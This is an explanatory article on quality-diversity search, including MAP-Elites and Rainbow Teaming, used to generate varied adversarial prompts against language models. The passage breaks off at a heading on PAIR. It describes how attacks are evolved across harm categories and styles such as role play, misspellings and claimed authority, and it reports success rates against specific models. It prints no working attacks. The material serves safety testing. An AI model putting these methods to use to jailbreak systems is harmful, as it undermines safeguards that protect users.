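# Quality-diversity search with language models for finding adversarial prompts and scenarios

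## Searching for many failures instead of one

Quality-diversity search (QD search) is a family of algorithms that look for a set of good solutions that differ from one another in ways the user specifies beforehand. It grew out of evolutionary robotics, where researchers wanted one run of a program to yield many working body plans or gaits. More recently, researchers have applied it to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails. Testers call the system under attack the target. It is usually a large language model, which produces text in reply to a written prompt, and a solution is then a prompt that leads the model to produce something its developers tried to prevent.

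*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to look for many different failures. First, testing only one route of attack leaves the others undiscovered. Second, developers who fine-tune a model for safety (train it further on chosen examples) need varied examples to make it resist many kinds of attack. If a tester hands over fifty prompts that all wrap the same sort of request in a story, the developer learns of only one weakness, and a model trained to refuse those prompts may remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

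The usual measure of red teaming, the attack success rate (ASR), does not distinguish between finding many different failures and finding the same one repeatedly. A judge, which may be another model, a classifier or a fixed rule, decides how serious the target's failure is, and ASR is the share of attacks that the judge counts as having produced a failure. Fifty near-copies of one working prompt can therefore have an ASR of 100%.

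### Why maximizing one score narrows the search

Much automated red teaming uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts. Training makes prompts that earn high rewards more likely. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to keep the attacker's prompts varied, gives the common objective. The reward $R(y)$ of a prompt $y$ is the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the target model's responses to it, and the goal of training is an attacker whose prompts have the highest expected reward.

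An attacker's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its attacks, so it can't exceed the reward of the best one. Suppose three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. An attacker that uses them equally often has an expected reward of 0.8, while one that uses only the first has 0.9. If two attacks tie at 0.9, every split between them has the same expected reward, so even then the objective doesn't reward variety. The result is called mode collapse, the tendency of a generator to return a few similar outputs although many are possible.

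In practice the collapse is seldom total. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured it in a 14-billion-parameter attacker that received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Its opponent was a smaller model that was further trained, in alternation with the attacker, on the attacks that had beaten it. Tava converted each attack into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together) and measured variety as the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful request. After 24 updates of the attacker, three separate runs retained 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's variety, while the share of test requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The successful attacks also shifted toward presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical, a strategy that accounted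 for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes and 63% of those in the last three batches of training attacks.

The exact size of the loss is somewhat uncertain. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in the embedding. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the spread remained. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results. In two of the three runs, the spread rose well above its starting value before it declined.

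The loss of diversity seems to come from the reward rather than from the opponent closing off attacks that used to work. Some attacks work more often than others, and an attacker trained only on success comes to favor them. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) applied the same training against an opponent that never changed. After twelve updates, that attacker retained about 50% of its spread, compared with 89% for the attacker whose opponent kept learning. This is thin evidence, because each condition was run only once.

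Narrowing is a tendency with exceptions. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that, among several trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks. However, the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

Adding a reward for being different may not stop an attacker from repeating itself, because attacks can differ in wording and be alike in everything else. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that rewarding variety in the surface text did not prevent collapse at the level of strategy. In comparisons reported in *Active Attacks* (2025), an attacker with a novelty reward still converged on prompts from a single hazard category. A request for variety therefore has to specify which differences matter, and QD search requires the tester to choose them before the search begins.

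### Solutions, descriptors and cells

Samvelyan and colleagues define QD search over a space $\mathcal{X}$ of all possible solutions, which here are prompts. A fitness function $f$ assigns each solution $x$ a score $f(x)$, which in red teaming measures how serious a failure the prompt produces. A descriptor function $d$ maps each solution to a point $d(x)$ in a second space, $\mathcal{Z}$, with one dimension for each feature of interest. For each point $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$, QD search looks for the solution with the highest fitness among those where $d(x) = z$.

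The features are called descriptors, or behavioral descriptors. They might be height and weight for a walking robot, or the category of harm and the style of persuasion for an attack. A feature space with continuous dimensions has infinitely many points, so the user divides each dimension into intervals or categories, and each combination of these is a cell. The best solution found so far for a cell is its elite. The archive is the stored collection of elites, which the search both builds and draws from.

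Descriptors determine each solution's cell, and when two solutions fall in the same cell, the one with higher fitness survives. An ordinary optimizer uses fitness but no descriptors, so every solution competes with every other.

### MAP-Elites step by step

The best-known QD algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it in about a dozen lines of pseudocode.

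1. Generate a number of starting solutions at random. Compute the fitness and descriptors of each and put it in its cell. Where several fall into one cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick one of the filled cells at random, all with equal chance, and take its elite as the parent.
3. Make a changed copy of the parent, the child. The procedure that makes the change is the mutation operator. (Some versions combine two parents.)
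4. Evaluate the child: compute $f$ and $d$.
5. Use $d$ to find the cell where the child belongs, which need not be the parent's cell.
6. If that cell is empty, store the child. If it has an occupant, keep the fitter of the two and discard the other.
7. Return to step 2 until the time or the computing budget runs out, or until the archive meets some target, such as a given share of filled cells.

Step 2 chooses parents regardless of fitness, so an elite with a poor score in an isolated cell becomes a parent as often as the best solution in the archive. In step 5, a solution from one cell can serve as the starting point for a solution in another, and a stored solution used this way is called a stepping stone.

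The user cannot write down a solution for each cell without running the search, because many solutions share a cell and nobody knows which cell a solution belongs to until they evaluate it. Some cells will stay empty, and Mouret and Clune distinguish two reasons. Either no solution with that combination of features exists, or one exists and the search missed it. These cases look the same in the results, so a tester cannot tell from an empty cell whether the target resists this kind of attack, the combination makes no sense, or the search was too short.

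Two numbers summarize an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. (Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that it is possible to fill, which in practice one has to estimate; the plain share of all cells is now more common.) The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use as their main measure, adds up the fitness of all elites:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

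Here $t$ is the number of cells and $Q_i$ is the highest fitness found in cell $i$, with 0 for an empty cell. Ten years later, *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) still reports these two measures in its review of the basics, along with the fitness of the best solution.

A small archive shows how coverage and QD-score change during a search. Its rows are three categories of harm, its columns are three styles of attack, and fitness ranges from 0 to 1. At the start, four of the nine cells hold elites, with fitness 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, so coverage is 4/9, or 44%, and the QD-score is 2.2. The search then produces three children.

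| | Role play | Misspelling | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 0.9 | empty, then 0.2 | 0.4, then 0.7 |
| **Violence** | 0.6 (a child with 0.5 fails) | empty | empty |
| **Cybercrime** | empty | 0.3 | empty |

The first child scores 0.7 and replaces the elite in its cell, which scored 0.4. Coverage stays at 44% and the QD-score rises to 2.5. The second child scores only 0.2, but its cell is empty, so the algorithm stores it. Coverage rises to 5/9, or 56%, and the QD-score rises to 2.7. The third child scores 0.5, less than the 0.6 of the elite in its cell, so the algorithm discards it and neither number changes.

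The search kept the weakest of the three children, which scored 0.2, and discarded a much stronger one, which scored 0.5. A search that kept the five best attacks overall would have done the opposite. The weaker child is useful because it is the first evidence about fraud combined with misspelling, and because it may become the parent of a better attack of that kind.

Unlike either measure, the archive's ASR can fall when the archive gains a cell and loses nothing. Suppose a fitness of 0.5 or more from the judge counts as a failure of the target. After the first child, three of four stored attacks succeed, an ASR of 75%. After the second, three of five succeed, an ASR of 60%. Comparing two methods by ASR alone can therefore favor the one that explored less.

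An archive can have full coverage and still contain many poor solutions. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites 20 times on a task where simulated robots drive through a maze, with 1,024 cells and a highest possible QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs scored above 950,000, but three filled every cell and scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Many of the elites in those three runs were robots that drove around inside a dead end near the start. The QD-score reveals this problem because it sums quality across cells, but it can't distinguish many weak elites from a few strong ones, since nine cells at 0.3 and three cells at 0.9 both sum to 2.7.

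### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

The idea draws on a criticism of objectives that Lehman and Stanley (2011) make in *Abandoning Objectives*. They argue that rewarding closeness to the goal often leads a search into dead ends, because the steps that reach the goal may look like steps away from it. Their example is the woven finger trap, which loosens only when a person pushes their fingers further in. They call such problems deceptive. Their algorithm, novelty search, which they first described in 2008, drops the objective and rewards each candidate for how far its behavior is, on average, from the most similar behaviors seen so far. On a deceptive maze, it found the exit in fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

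Searching for novelty alone does not select for quality. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) added selection for quality, but only among similar solutions. They evolved simulated creatures to travel as far as possible, and described each body by its height, mass and number of active joints. In earlier systems of this kind, each run had converged on the body plan that was easiest to make move. Lehman and Stanley blamed competition among all creatures, in which a tall, light creature must outrun a compact one to survive. They instead scored each creature by how many of its 15 nearest neighbors in body shape it outperformed, and also rewarded unusual shapes.

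They compared four selection methods over 15 runs each: distance traveled alone, novelty alone, novelty with global competition, and novelty with local competition. Novelty alone produced a wide range of bodies that hardly moved. Global competition produced the creature that traveled farthest, but its runs generally ended with one body plan. Local competition covered the range of bodies as well as novelty alone did and made the best use of each region, often keeping worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures side by side. Its top score was lower than global competition's.

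MAP-Elites keeps the local competition and simplifies the rest by replacing the search for nearest neighbors with fixed cells. Each candidate competes only with the occupant of its cell. Mouret and Clune tested it on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns, using connection cost and modularity as descriptors. Over 20 runs, it filled more cells, and with better networks, than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling.

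MAP-Elites also found better single solutions than the conventional algorithm, which searched only for the best score. Lehman and Stanley's search, by contrast, lost some performance in its best solutions. Mouret and Clune offer a likely explanation: the pattern task is deceptive, so a search that follows only the best score gets stuck. When they traced the ancestry of four elites, the lineages passed through many distant parts of the grid, as one would expect if solutions there had served as stepping stones. They call their paper a preliminary draft with data subject to change, so its figures deserve less weight than the algorithm, which others have since used widely. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists among its later uses Meta's search for adversarial prompts against its Llama 3 models.

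On the harder mazes in experiments by Pugh and colleagues, searches whose descriptors recorded only which way the robot faced solved the maze less often than a plain search for the exit. Searches that used the robot's final position did better than the plain search. Separate cells do not by themselves protect against dead ends, because much depends on which features define the cells.

### What a language-model version needs

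In robotics, a solution is typically a list of numbers, and a mutation adds a little random noise to it. Bendib and colleagues remark that when those numbers are the weights of a neural network, random changes almost never produce useful behavior. Random changes to the letters of a sentence are no more promising. A version for prompts therefore needs a language model as its mutator, instructed to rewrite a stored attack so that the child is still readable and differs from its parent in some intended way.

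The search also needs a judge. A simulator can measure how far a creature traveled, but deciding whether a response is dangerous, or more dangerous than another, takes judgment. The judge may score each attack, or it may only compare two responses and pick the more dangerous one. Comparisons are enough for step 6 of the algorithm, where the child is compared with the occupant of its cell, but a QD-score requires numerical scores.

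The last part is a set of descriptors and a way to assign them. A creature's height can be measured, but a person or a program has to assign labels like "fraud" or "role play". One method follows MAP-Elites literally and classifies each child after the mutator has written it. The other, which Rainbow Teaming uses, chooses the cell first and instructs the mutator to write an attack that belongs there. The first method puts an attack in the wrong cell when the classifier makes a mistake, and the second does so when the mutator doesn't follow its instructions.

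## Language models as mutation operators

Random mutation suits solutions made of continuous numbers, because a small enough change to a weight or a length usually changes the solution's behavior only slightly. Text and code have no equally small steps. Changing one character can rename a variable that the rest of a program depends on and stop the program from running. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes this difficulty as an unsolved problem in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection.

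The search needs edits that change what a program does but leave it working, and random editing seldom produces them. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that over 30% of random mutations to 22 programs left the programs' test results unchanged. A child that behaves just like its parent lands in the same cell with the same fitness, so it adds nothing to the archive.

Genetic programmers have usually worked around this by restricting the language to a small set of functions, variables and control structures, chosen so that random combinations have a reasonable chance of running. Choosing them takes expertise in each new domain, and evolution can use only the parts that someone included.

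### A model trained on code changes

*Evolution through Large Models* introduces a method of the same name (ELM), in which a language model writes the edit. Lehman and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained on code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. Each recorded change has a diff, which lists the lines removed and added, and a commit message, which briefly states the purpose of the change. The model learned to predict the diff from the file and the commit message. People mostly make changes that leave a program working, so a model that imitates them is more likely to do the same than a random edit would be.

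To mutate a stored program, ELM gives this diff model the program and a commit message for a change that nobody has made yet. The model then supplies a change to fit the message. In the main experiment, where each program builds a walking robot, ELM picks one of three messages at random:

- With a probability of 40%, the message states that someone changed the function that builds the robot.
- With a probability of 30%, it states that someone changed the parameters in that function.
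- With a probability of 30%, it states that someone made a small change to the function.

The messages steer the kind and size of the edit without specifying what to change. A researcher can adjust both by rewording a sentence.

### Repairing several bugs in one step

Lehman and colleagues compared how well the diff model and classical mutation could repair 4-Parity, a short function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it, first misnaming the four variables one at a time and then changing the divisor from two to three. Each operator had one step to fix the faulty program so that it passed its tests.

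The task is hard for random mutation because several edits have to be right at once. If a random mutation had a one in twenty chance of repairing each bug, and the repairs were independent, it would repair all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. In the experiment, the success rate of classical mutation fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with all five it produced no working program in 100,000 trials. The diff model could repair all five in one step. Its success rate hardly changed as more variables were misnamed, and dropped only with the changed divisor, which was a different kind of bug. People who correct one misnamed variable usually make the same correction to the others, so an operator that imitates people tends to make these corrections together.

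Lehman and colleagues helped classical mutation by restricting it to swapping single elements of the program, the only kind of edit the repair required, and by tuning its mutation rate by hand. But the diff model also had an advantage, because it was given the commit message "Fixed bugs" and a comment in the code explaining what the function should do, neither of which classical mutation can use. The test therefore measures both how well an operator uses a stated goal and how well it coordinates edits. A second task, repairing a quadratic formula with two plus signs changed to minus signs, gave the model less help because the description didn't specify the signs. On that task, the second bug sharply reduced classical mutation's success but didn't affect the diff model's.

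Special training on diffs was unnecessary. OpenAI's general models at the time repaired the 4-Parity code more often than the diff model did when given either an instruction to edit the code or a suitably written prompt. A search for adversarial prompts can therefore use an ordinary language model as its mutator.

### Walking robots

The main experiment uses ELM inside MAP-Elites to design robots in Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulation of robots built from point masses and oscillating springs. Each solution is a Python program that outputs a list of a robot's masses and springs. Its fitness is the distance the robot travels over flat ground in a fixed time, and the descriptors are the robot's height, width and mass. Lehman and colleagues divided each descriptor into 12 intervals, which gives 1,728 cells.

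The search ran three times from each of four simple, hand-written programs, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run. One program builds a square, one arranges masses in a circle, and two place masses on a grid and connect them by a formula. Runs from nearly all the starting programs filled most or all of the search's grid, although the model had seen no Sodarace programs in training. Runs from the square were slowest because the search had to discover loops or repeated function calls that could join many squares before it could reach the cells for heavy robots, and in some runs this took a long time.

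Lehman and colleagues then collected the diffs that had produced programs added to the archive and fine-tuned the model on them. With the fine-tuned model, the search filled more cells and reached a higher QD-score, and a larger share of the proposed diffs produced programs that ran. The reported results use one round of fine-tuning because further rounds brought diminishing returns in preliminary trials.

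They also used the solutions as training data. For each cell, they took every program ever admitted that achieved at least half of the best fitness seen there. This gave about 280,000 programs in all, and they trained models to write such programs directly. A sample of 1,024 programs from these models had about the same coverage and QD-score as a sample of the same size from the training data.

The training data excluded all runs that began from the circular robot. Those runs had high QD-scores, but many of their robots moved chaotically, in ways that seemed to work only on flat ground. The starting program thus influenced what kind of solution the search found, even where the grid filled up.

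These runs compare different starting programs and versions of the diff model, and none uses random mutation. The evidence that a language model mutates code better than random edits therefore comes from the two small repair tasks. The robot runs show that a language model used as a mutation operator can fill a large archive in an unfamiliar domain.

### Crossover by continuing a pattern

Crossover is a mutation operator with more than one parent. The classical version cuts two parents at the same point and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other, which seldom yields a sensible sentence. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) instead uses few-shot prompting, which means showing a model several examples of what it should produce. The procedure lists a few randomly chosen parents in a prompt, lets the model continue the list, and treats each valid new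 entry as a child. The prompt does not need to tell the model to combine the parents. A model trained to predict text tends to continue a list with more items of the same kind, so features that the parents share are likely to persist while others vary.

The first test used strings of ones and zeros. With only three parents in the prompt, an 800-million-parameter model reliably produced new strings of the right length that resembled their parents. The next test evolved ten-digit strings toward all ones, with fitness measured by the number of ones. The model's crossover reached the goal in 16 of 20 runs, while classical crossover with occasional random flips reached it in all 20. Any random edit on this task leaves a valid string, so the language model could not help by preventing invalid ones.

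In an experiment closer to adversarial prompting, Meyerson and colleagues tried to make three pessimistic quotations more positive while changing them as little as possible. Fitness was the probability that a sentiment classifier assigned to "positive". The only descriptor was embedding distance from the original sentence, divided into 30 cells. Each MAP-Elites run had 2,500 evaluations, with three elites as parents each time. A control generated 2,500 sentences using only the three original quotations as parents. Over ten runs per quotation, MAP-Elites had a higher QD-score than the control for all three quotations (p < 0.00001).

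The control used the same model and the same number of attempts, so the gain came from feeding improved sentences back into the prompt. The test does not separate the effect of the grid from the effect of selection in general. However, in cells far from the original, the search often stored repetitive praise unrelated to the quotation, and some elites were ungrammatical. The classifier rewarded positive sentiment, and the fitness function did not measure coherence.

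In a third test, Meyerson and colleagues compared the method with classical crossover by evolving prompts to make an image generator's pictures as red, green or blue as possible. Classical crossover, which cuts and joins prompts, works fairly well here because image generators tolerate garbled text. The language model's crossover did substantially better over nine runs, but only when the model's own prompt began with a line describing the task. Without that line, the two operators performed about equally. The advantage came mainly from stating the goal in words, much as the diff model benefited from its commit message.

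Showing more parents also helped with code. When Meyerson and colleagues repeated the Sodarace experiment with one, two or three parents per prompt, more parents generally led to more filled cells and higher QD-scores. With the largest of their three models (6 billion parameters), about 30% of the children were valid robots. The order of the parents also mattered in tests with strings of digits, where listing them from worst to best produced better children than the reverse order because the model continued the upward trend.

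### Edits to a list of attributes

A search for attacks can also avoid broken text by never editing text. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, represents each attack as a short list of attributes: a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a text encoding and a persona. It uses six strategies, such as role play and claimed authority, and six encoding options, including no encoding. A program turns the list into a prompt by filling in templates.

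The paper names four mutation operators: one changes the strategy, one changes the encoding, one changes the structure of the prompt, and one combines several changes. Crossover swaps attributes between two attacks. Language models are used only as targets. Neither mutation nor crossover uses one, and the judge is a rule that looks for typical refusal phrases. Mitra has in effect returned to the older approach of genetic programming, with a small vocabulary chosen so that every combination is well formed.

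Such an operator takes little compute, and its changes are easy to trace because a tester knows exactly which attribute differs between parent and child. It also produces a correspondingly narrow range of prompts. The search filled 36 of the archive's 216 cells, which are formed from the strategies, the encodings and six ranges of prompt length. Coverage stopped growing around generation 20 of 30, and Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was sufficient for such a small space. Another possible explanation is that fixed templates produce prompts of only a few different lengths, which would have put many cells out of reach from the start. The "multi-turn" label can also mislead, since that strategy still sends the target a single message because a template can't respond to the target's replies.

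Against GPT-4o-mini, the search did best when it combined a hypothetical or multi-turn framing with an encoding. Every strategy tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply, so selection had no basis for preferring one of the operator's proposals over another. These results are rough, because the judge was wrong on about 12% of a sample of 50 replies that Mitra checked by hand.

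### Asking for a given amount of change

A user can set the strength of random numerical mutation, but a prompted model has no such setting. A simple remedy is to specify the amount of change in the prompt. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (2024) tries increasingly strict prompts that tell a model to change a stated percentage of a program's code. *Optimizing Photonic Structures with Large Language Model Driven Algorithm Discovery* (2025) draws the percentage at random from a heavy-tailed distribution, so most requests are for small edits and a few are for large ones.

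The number of changed lines says little about how differently a program will behave. Reversing one comparison can alter nearly every decision it makes, while a long rewrite may alter none. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, therefore trained a mutator to produce a requested amount of change in behavior. Their programs decide when to buy and sell in financial markets. They ran parent and child on the same historical data and counted how often the two differed:

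$$d(\pi_a, \pi_b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[\pi_a(s_t) \neq \pi_b(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the two programs, $s_t$ is the state of the market at time $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the programs give different trading signals and 0 otherwise. A distance of 0.2 means the signals differ at one time step in five.

To create training data, Siper and colleagues damaged successful trading programs step by step with random grammatical edits, then reversed the sequences to obtain changes that improve a program, each with a measured distance. They sorted the distances into low, medium and high, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make a change of the requested size to a plain-English description of the program. The same model then translated the changed description into code. In a second stage, they showed the model pairs of children from one parent and trained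 it to prefer the child whose distance better matched the request.

They ran 36 searches with each of seven operators, 252 in total. The table gives results for five of the operators. A larger area under the search curve means the search found good programs sooner. The held-out score is the average return relative to risk on later market data that the search had not used.

| Mutation operator | Correlation of requested and actual change | Area under search curve | Mean held-out score |
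|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | not reported | −109.0 | −0.22 |
| Trained with strength words alone | 0.018 | 436.9 | −0.06 |
| Trained on measured distances | 0.310 | 527.9 | 0.48 |
| The same, with preference training | 0.824 | 751.2 | 0.45 |
| Hand-designed random edits to code | not reported | 569.9 | 0.35 |

The words "low", "medium" and "high" had almost no effect on the model's edits until training tied them to measured distances. After preference training, 86% of the edits for "low" requests adjusted numerical parameters, while edits for "high" requests almost never did and instead replaced indicators, reversed comparisons and restructured rules.

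The table also shows that hand-designed edits beat the untrained language model by a wide margin in a specialized language that the model had not learned. The model needed both stages of training to find good programs faster than those edits did. Preference training made the search quicker but did not improve the mean held-out score.

Adapting this operator to attacks would require new training data and a way to compare a target model's answers. The model can answer one prompt in several ways, so a tester would first have to decide which differences count as a change in behavior. This problem doesn't arise with trading programs, because a program gives the same signals every time it runs on the same data. The distance is therefore exact and takes little compute.

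### The model's own preferences

Training makes a language model's edits fluent, but it also makes some fluent edits much more likely than others. Lehman and colleagues noticed this when designing the commands that Sodarace programs use to build robots. The diff model made more useful changes when those commands looked like ordinary Python than when the programs filled in a data structure directly, though both approaches could describe the same robots. The model also often inserted nonsensical comments.

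A language model's preference for patterns common in its training text can help the search. When Meyerson and colleagues evolved mathematical formulas to fit a dataset, a model trained on scientific papers found better formulas than a general model of similar size. The formulas also stayed short without any reward for brevity, which the researchers attribute partly to people's habit of writing compact ones. In a search for attacks, the same preference could favor the kinds of persuasion that are common in the mutator's training text, even if the target is more vulnerable to other kinds.

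The model's preferences can also limit a search. In the image experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model write prompts without showing it any examples. Its best result soon stopped improving, and prompts picked at random from a collection written by people eventually did better because they were more varied. Repeated rewriting alone does not solve this problem. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) found that models repeatedly rewriting a program kept returning to the same few structures, while a classical operator did not converge to a comparable degree. Rainbow Teaming depends less on the mutator's preferences because it chooses each child's cell in advance.

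## How Rainbow Teaming works

Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites to prompts and uses language models for every main step of the search. It needs only the target model's replies, so a tester can run it without access to the model's weights.

For their main safety experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues built a ten-by-ten archive. The rows are risk categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud and scams, cybercrime, and terrorism. The columns are attack styles: slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios, and uncommon dialects. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt and the target's reply to it.

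An instruction-following version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters serves as both mutator and judge. The search doesn't need an existing collection of attacks because a model writes the first prompts, guided by the risk categories, and then rewrites them in the attack styles.

### One iteration

As in MAP-Elites, each iteration begins by drawing a parent uniformly at random from the prompts stored in the archive. In Samvelyan and colleagues' example, the parent comes from the cell for criminal planning and role play.

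The search then picks a destination, which must be a different cell, and favors cells whose current attack has low fitness. Fitness here is the probability, according to a safety classifier called Llama Guard, that the target's reply is unsafe. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, give the rule explicitly for their extension of the method:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{\exp\left((1-F_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{k,l}\exp\left((1-F_{kl})/T\right)}$$

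Here $F_{ij}$ is the fitness of the attack in row $i$ and column $j$, and $T$ is a temperature that sets how strongly the search prefers weak cells. (The pseudocode for Rainbow Teaming has $F/T$ in the exponent without a minus sign. That would favor strong cells, but the comment next to it and the main text both describe a bias toward weak ones, so this is probably a misprint.)

Both teams set $T$ to 0.1, which makes the preference very strong. A cell with a fitness of 0.1 is about 3,000 times as likely to be the destination as a cell with a fitness of 0.9. If 99 cells had reached 0.9 and one remained at 0.1, about 97% of attempts would go to that one cell. This is efficient if the cell only needs more attempts, but if no attack can succeed there, the search will keep using most of its attempts on it.

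The mutator rewrites the parent once for each descriptor, so twice in this archive. If the destination is the cell for fraud and misspellings, the first rewrite changes the risk category to fraud and the second changes the attack style to misspellings. Both rewrites are usually needed, because 81 of the 99 possible parents differ from the destination in both category and style. The first rewrite uses one set of examples for all ten categories, while the second uses separate handwritten examples for each style. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld these mutation prompts to prevent misuse.

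In the worked example, the first rewrite changes the crime but keeps the role-play framing, and the second adds misspellings. The child prompt is still a role play, even though it is stored in the archive under misspellings. Attack styles can overlap, and an instruction to add one doesn't necessarily remove another.

Before querying the target, the search checks that the child differs enough from its parent. It uses BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures the overlap in short word sequences between two texts, and discards the roughly 24% of children that score 0.6 or higher against their parent. The check compares a child only with its parent, so it can't detect that the child closely resembles an attack elsewhere in the archive.

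The target then replies to the child prompt. If the child's destination cell is empty, the search stores the child there. Otherwise, the judge receives the target's replies to the child and to the cell's current occupant, without the prompts, and picks the more unsafe reply. It repeats the comparison several times, swapping the order of the replies, and the child replaces the occupant if its reply wins the majority.

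The judge alone decides which attack survives in a cell. Fitness, which is Llama Guard's score, affects only how often the search tries each cell. A child can therefore replace the attack in a cell and lower the cell's recorded fitness, if the judge prefers the reply to the child but Llama Guard gives that reply a lower probability of being unsafe.

### Choosing the cell before writing the attack

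The main departure from MAP-Elites is the order of the steps, since Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before the mutator writes the attack. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons:

- The search doesn't need a classifier to sort attacks into cells, which could make mistakes.
- The mutator can't neglect whole categories. Left to choose for itself, a language model might return to a few familiar kinds of attack.
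- The search can concentrate on cells that still lack an effective attack. In MAP-Elites, a child may land in a cell that already has a good solution.

The second reason is the most relevant to mode collapse. A mutator that tends to write role plays is still asked for misspellings and slang, because the search assigns those styles. But if it writes another role play when asked for slang, that attack still competes for the slang cell.

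This order also gives up one advantage of MAP-Elites, which can make use of unexpected results. If a tall robot's offspring turns out to be short and fast, MAP-Elites moves it to the cell for short robots. Rainbow Teaming does not move an attack that misses its assigned category. An excellent role play written for the slang cell competes only with the attack already there, and the search discards it if it loses.

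Coverage is also less informative than in MAP-Elites, where a filled cell is evidence that a solution with those features exists. Rainbow Teaming can fill a cell by requesting a prompt for it, whether or not the prompt works. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore report the archive's attack success rate (ASR) for their safety experiments. Since each finished archive has exactly 100 prompts, its ASR is also the share of cells with a working attack, and it can't rise just because a search left difficult cells empty.

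### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search for 2,000 iterations against each of four small models, with three independent runs per model. GPT-4 classified the replies as safe or unsafe. The archives reached an attack success rate of about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rate was also at least 90% against the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat, so larger models were not clearly safer. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures can't be used to estimate how current models would fare.

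An ASR of 92% means 92 of the 100 attacks in the final archive worked. The success rate across all attempts could be much lower, because each archived attack was selected from hundreds of attempts.

Samvelyan and colleagues also evaluated the archives with Llama Guard. GPT-4 counted any unsafe reply, while Llama Guard counted a reply only if it violated the risk category assigned to the attack. Llama Guard's figure for Llama 2-chat 7B was still slightly higher than GPT-4's, at 95%. The GPT-4 figure is more independent because Llama Guard's scores also guided the search.

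The attack success rate (ASR) depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The main experiments used no system prompt. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2-chat 7B one that emphasized helpfulness, the ASR, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 82%. With an older system prompt that also emphasized safety, it fell to 51%, but developers had withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A high ASR against a model with no system prompt may therefore overstate the risk of a product built on that model.

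### Do stored attacks help?

Rainbow Teaming draws parents from an archive because an attack in one category may work in another after small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this with two controls on Llama 2-chat 7B.

The first, called "no stepping stones", writes new prompts without using the stored attacks. It generates a prompt for a risk category and then rewrites it in an attack style, just as the full method does to create its initial archive. New prompts still compete for cells, so this control tests whether building on earlier winners works better than making many fresh attempts.

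The second, "same cell mutations", does use stored attacks as parents, but each child must compete for its parent's cell, so an attack on one topic can improve over time but can never be the starting point for an attack on another. This control is meant to test whether moving between categories helps.

Rainbow Teaming reached a higher ASR than either control, whether GPT-4 or Llama Guard was used to judge the responses. Samvelyan and colleagues plot the results as curves averaged over three runs but don't give the gaps as numbers. The advantage over fresh attempts is consistent with Meyerson and colleagues' experiment on sentences, in which feeding improved versions back to the model beat repeated attempts from the original quotations. A similar control on trivia questions also did worse than the full method.

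The evidence that moving between categories helps is weaker, because the second control seems to change more than one thing. Rainbow Teaming samples parents evenly across the archive but favors weak cells as destinations. If children must stay in their parents' cells and parents are still sampled evenly, attempts are spread evenly too, and the search no longer favors weak cells. The similarity check may also reject more children, because the mutator needs to change little in a prompt that already fits the requested categories. A better control would choose weak cells just as often and take the parent from the same cell.

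Both controls keep the grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, so they test how the search should fill a grid but not whether using a grid produces more varied attacks than searching without one.

### Comparison with PAIR

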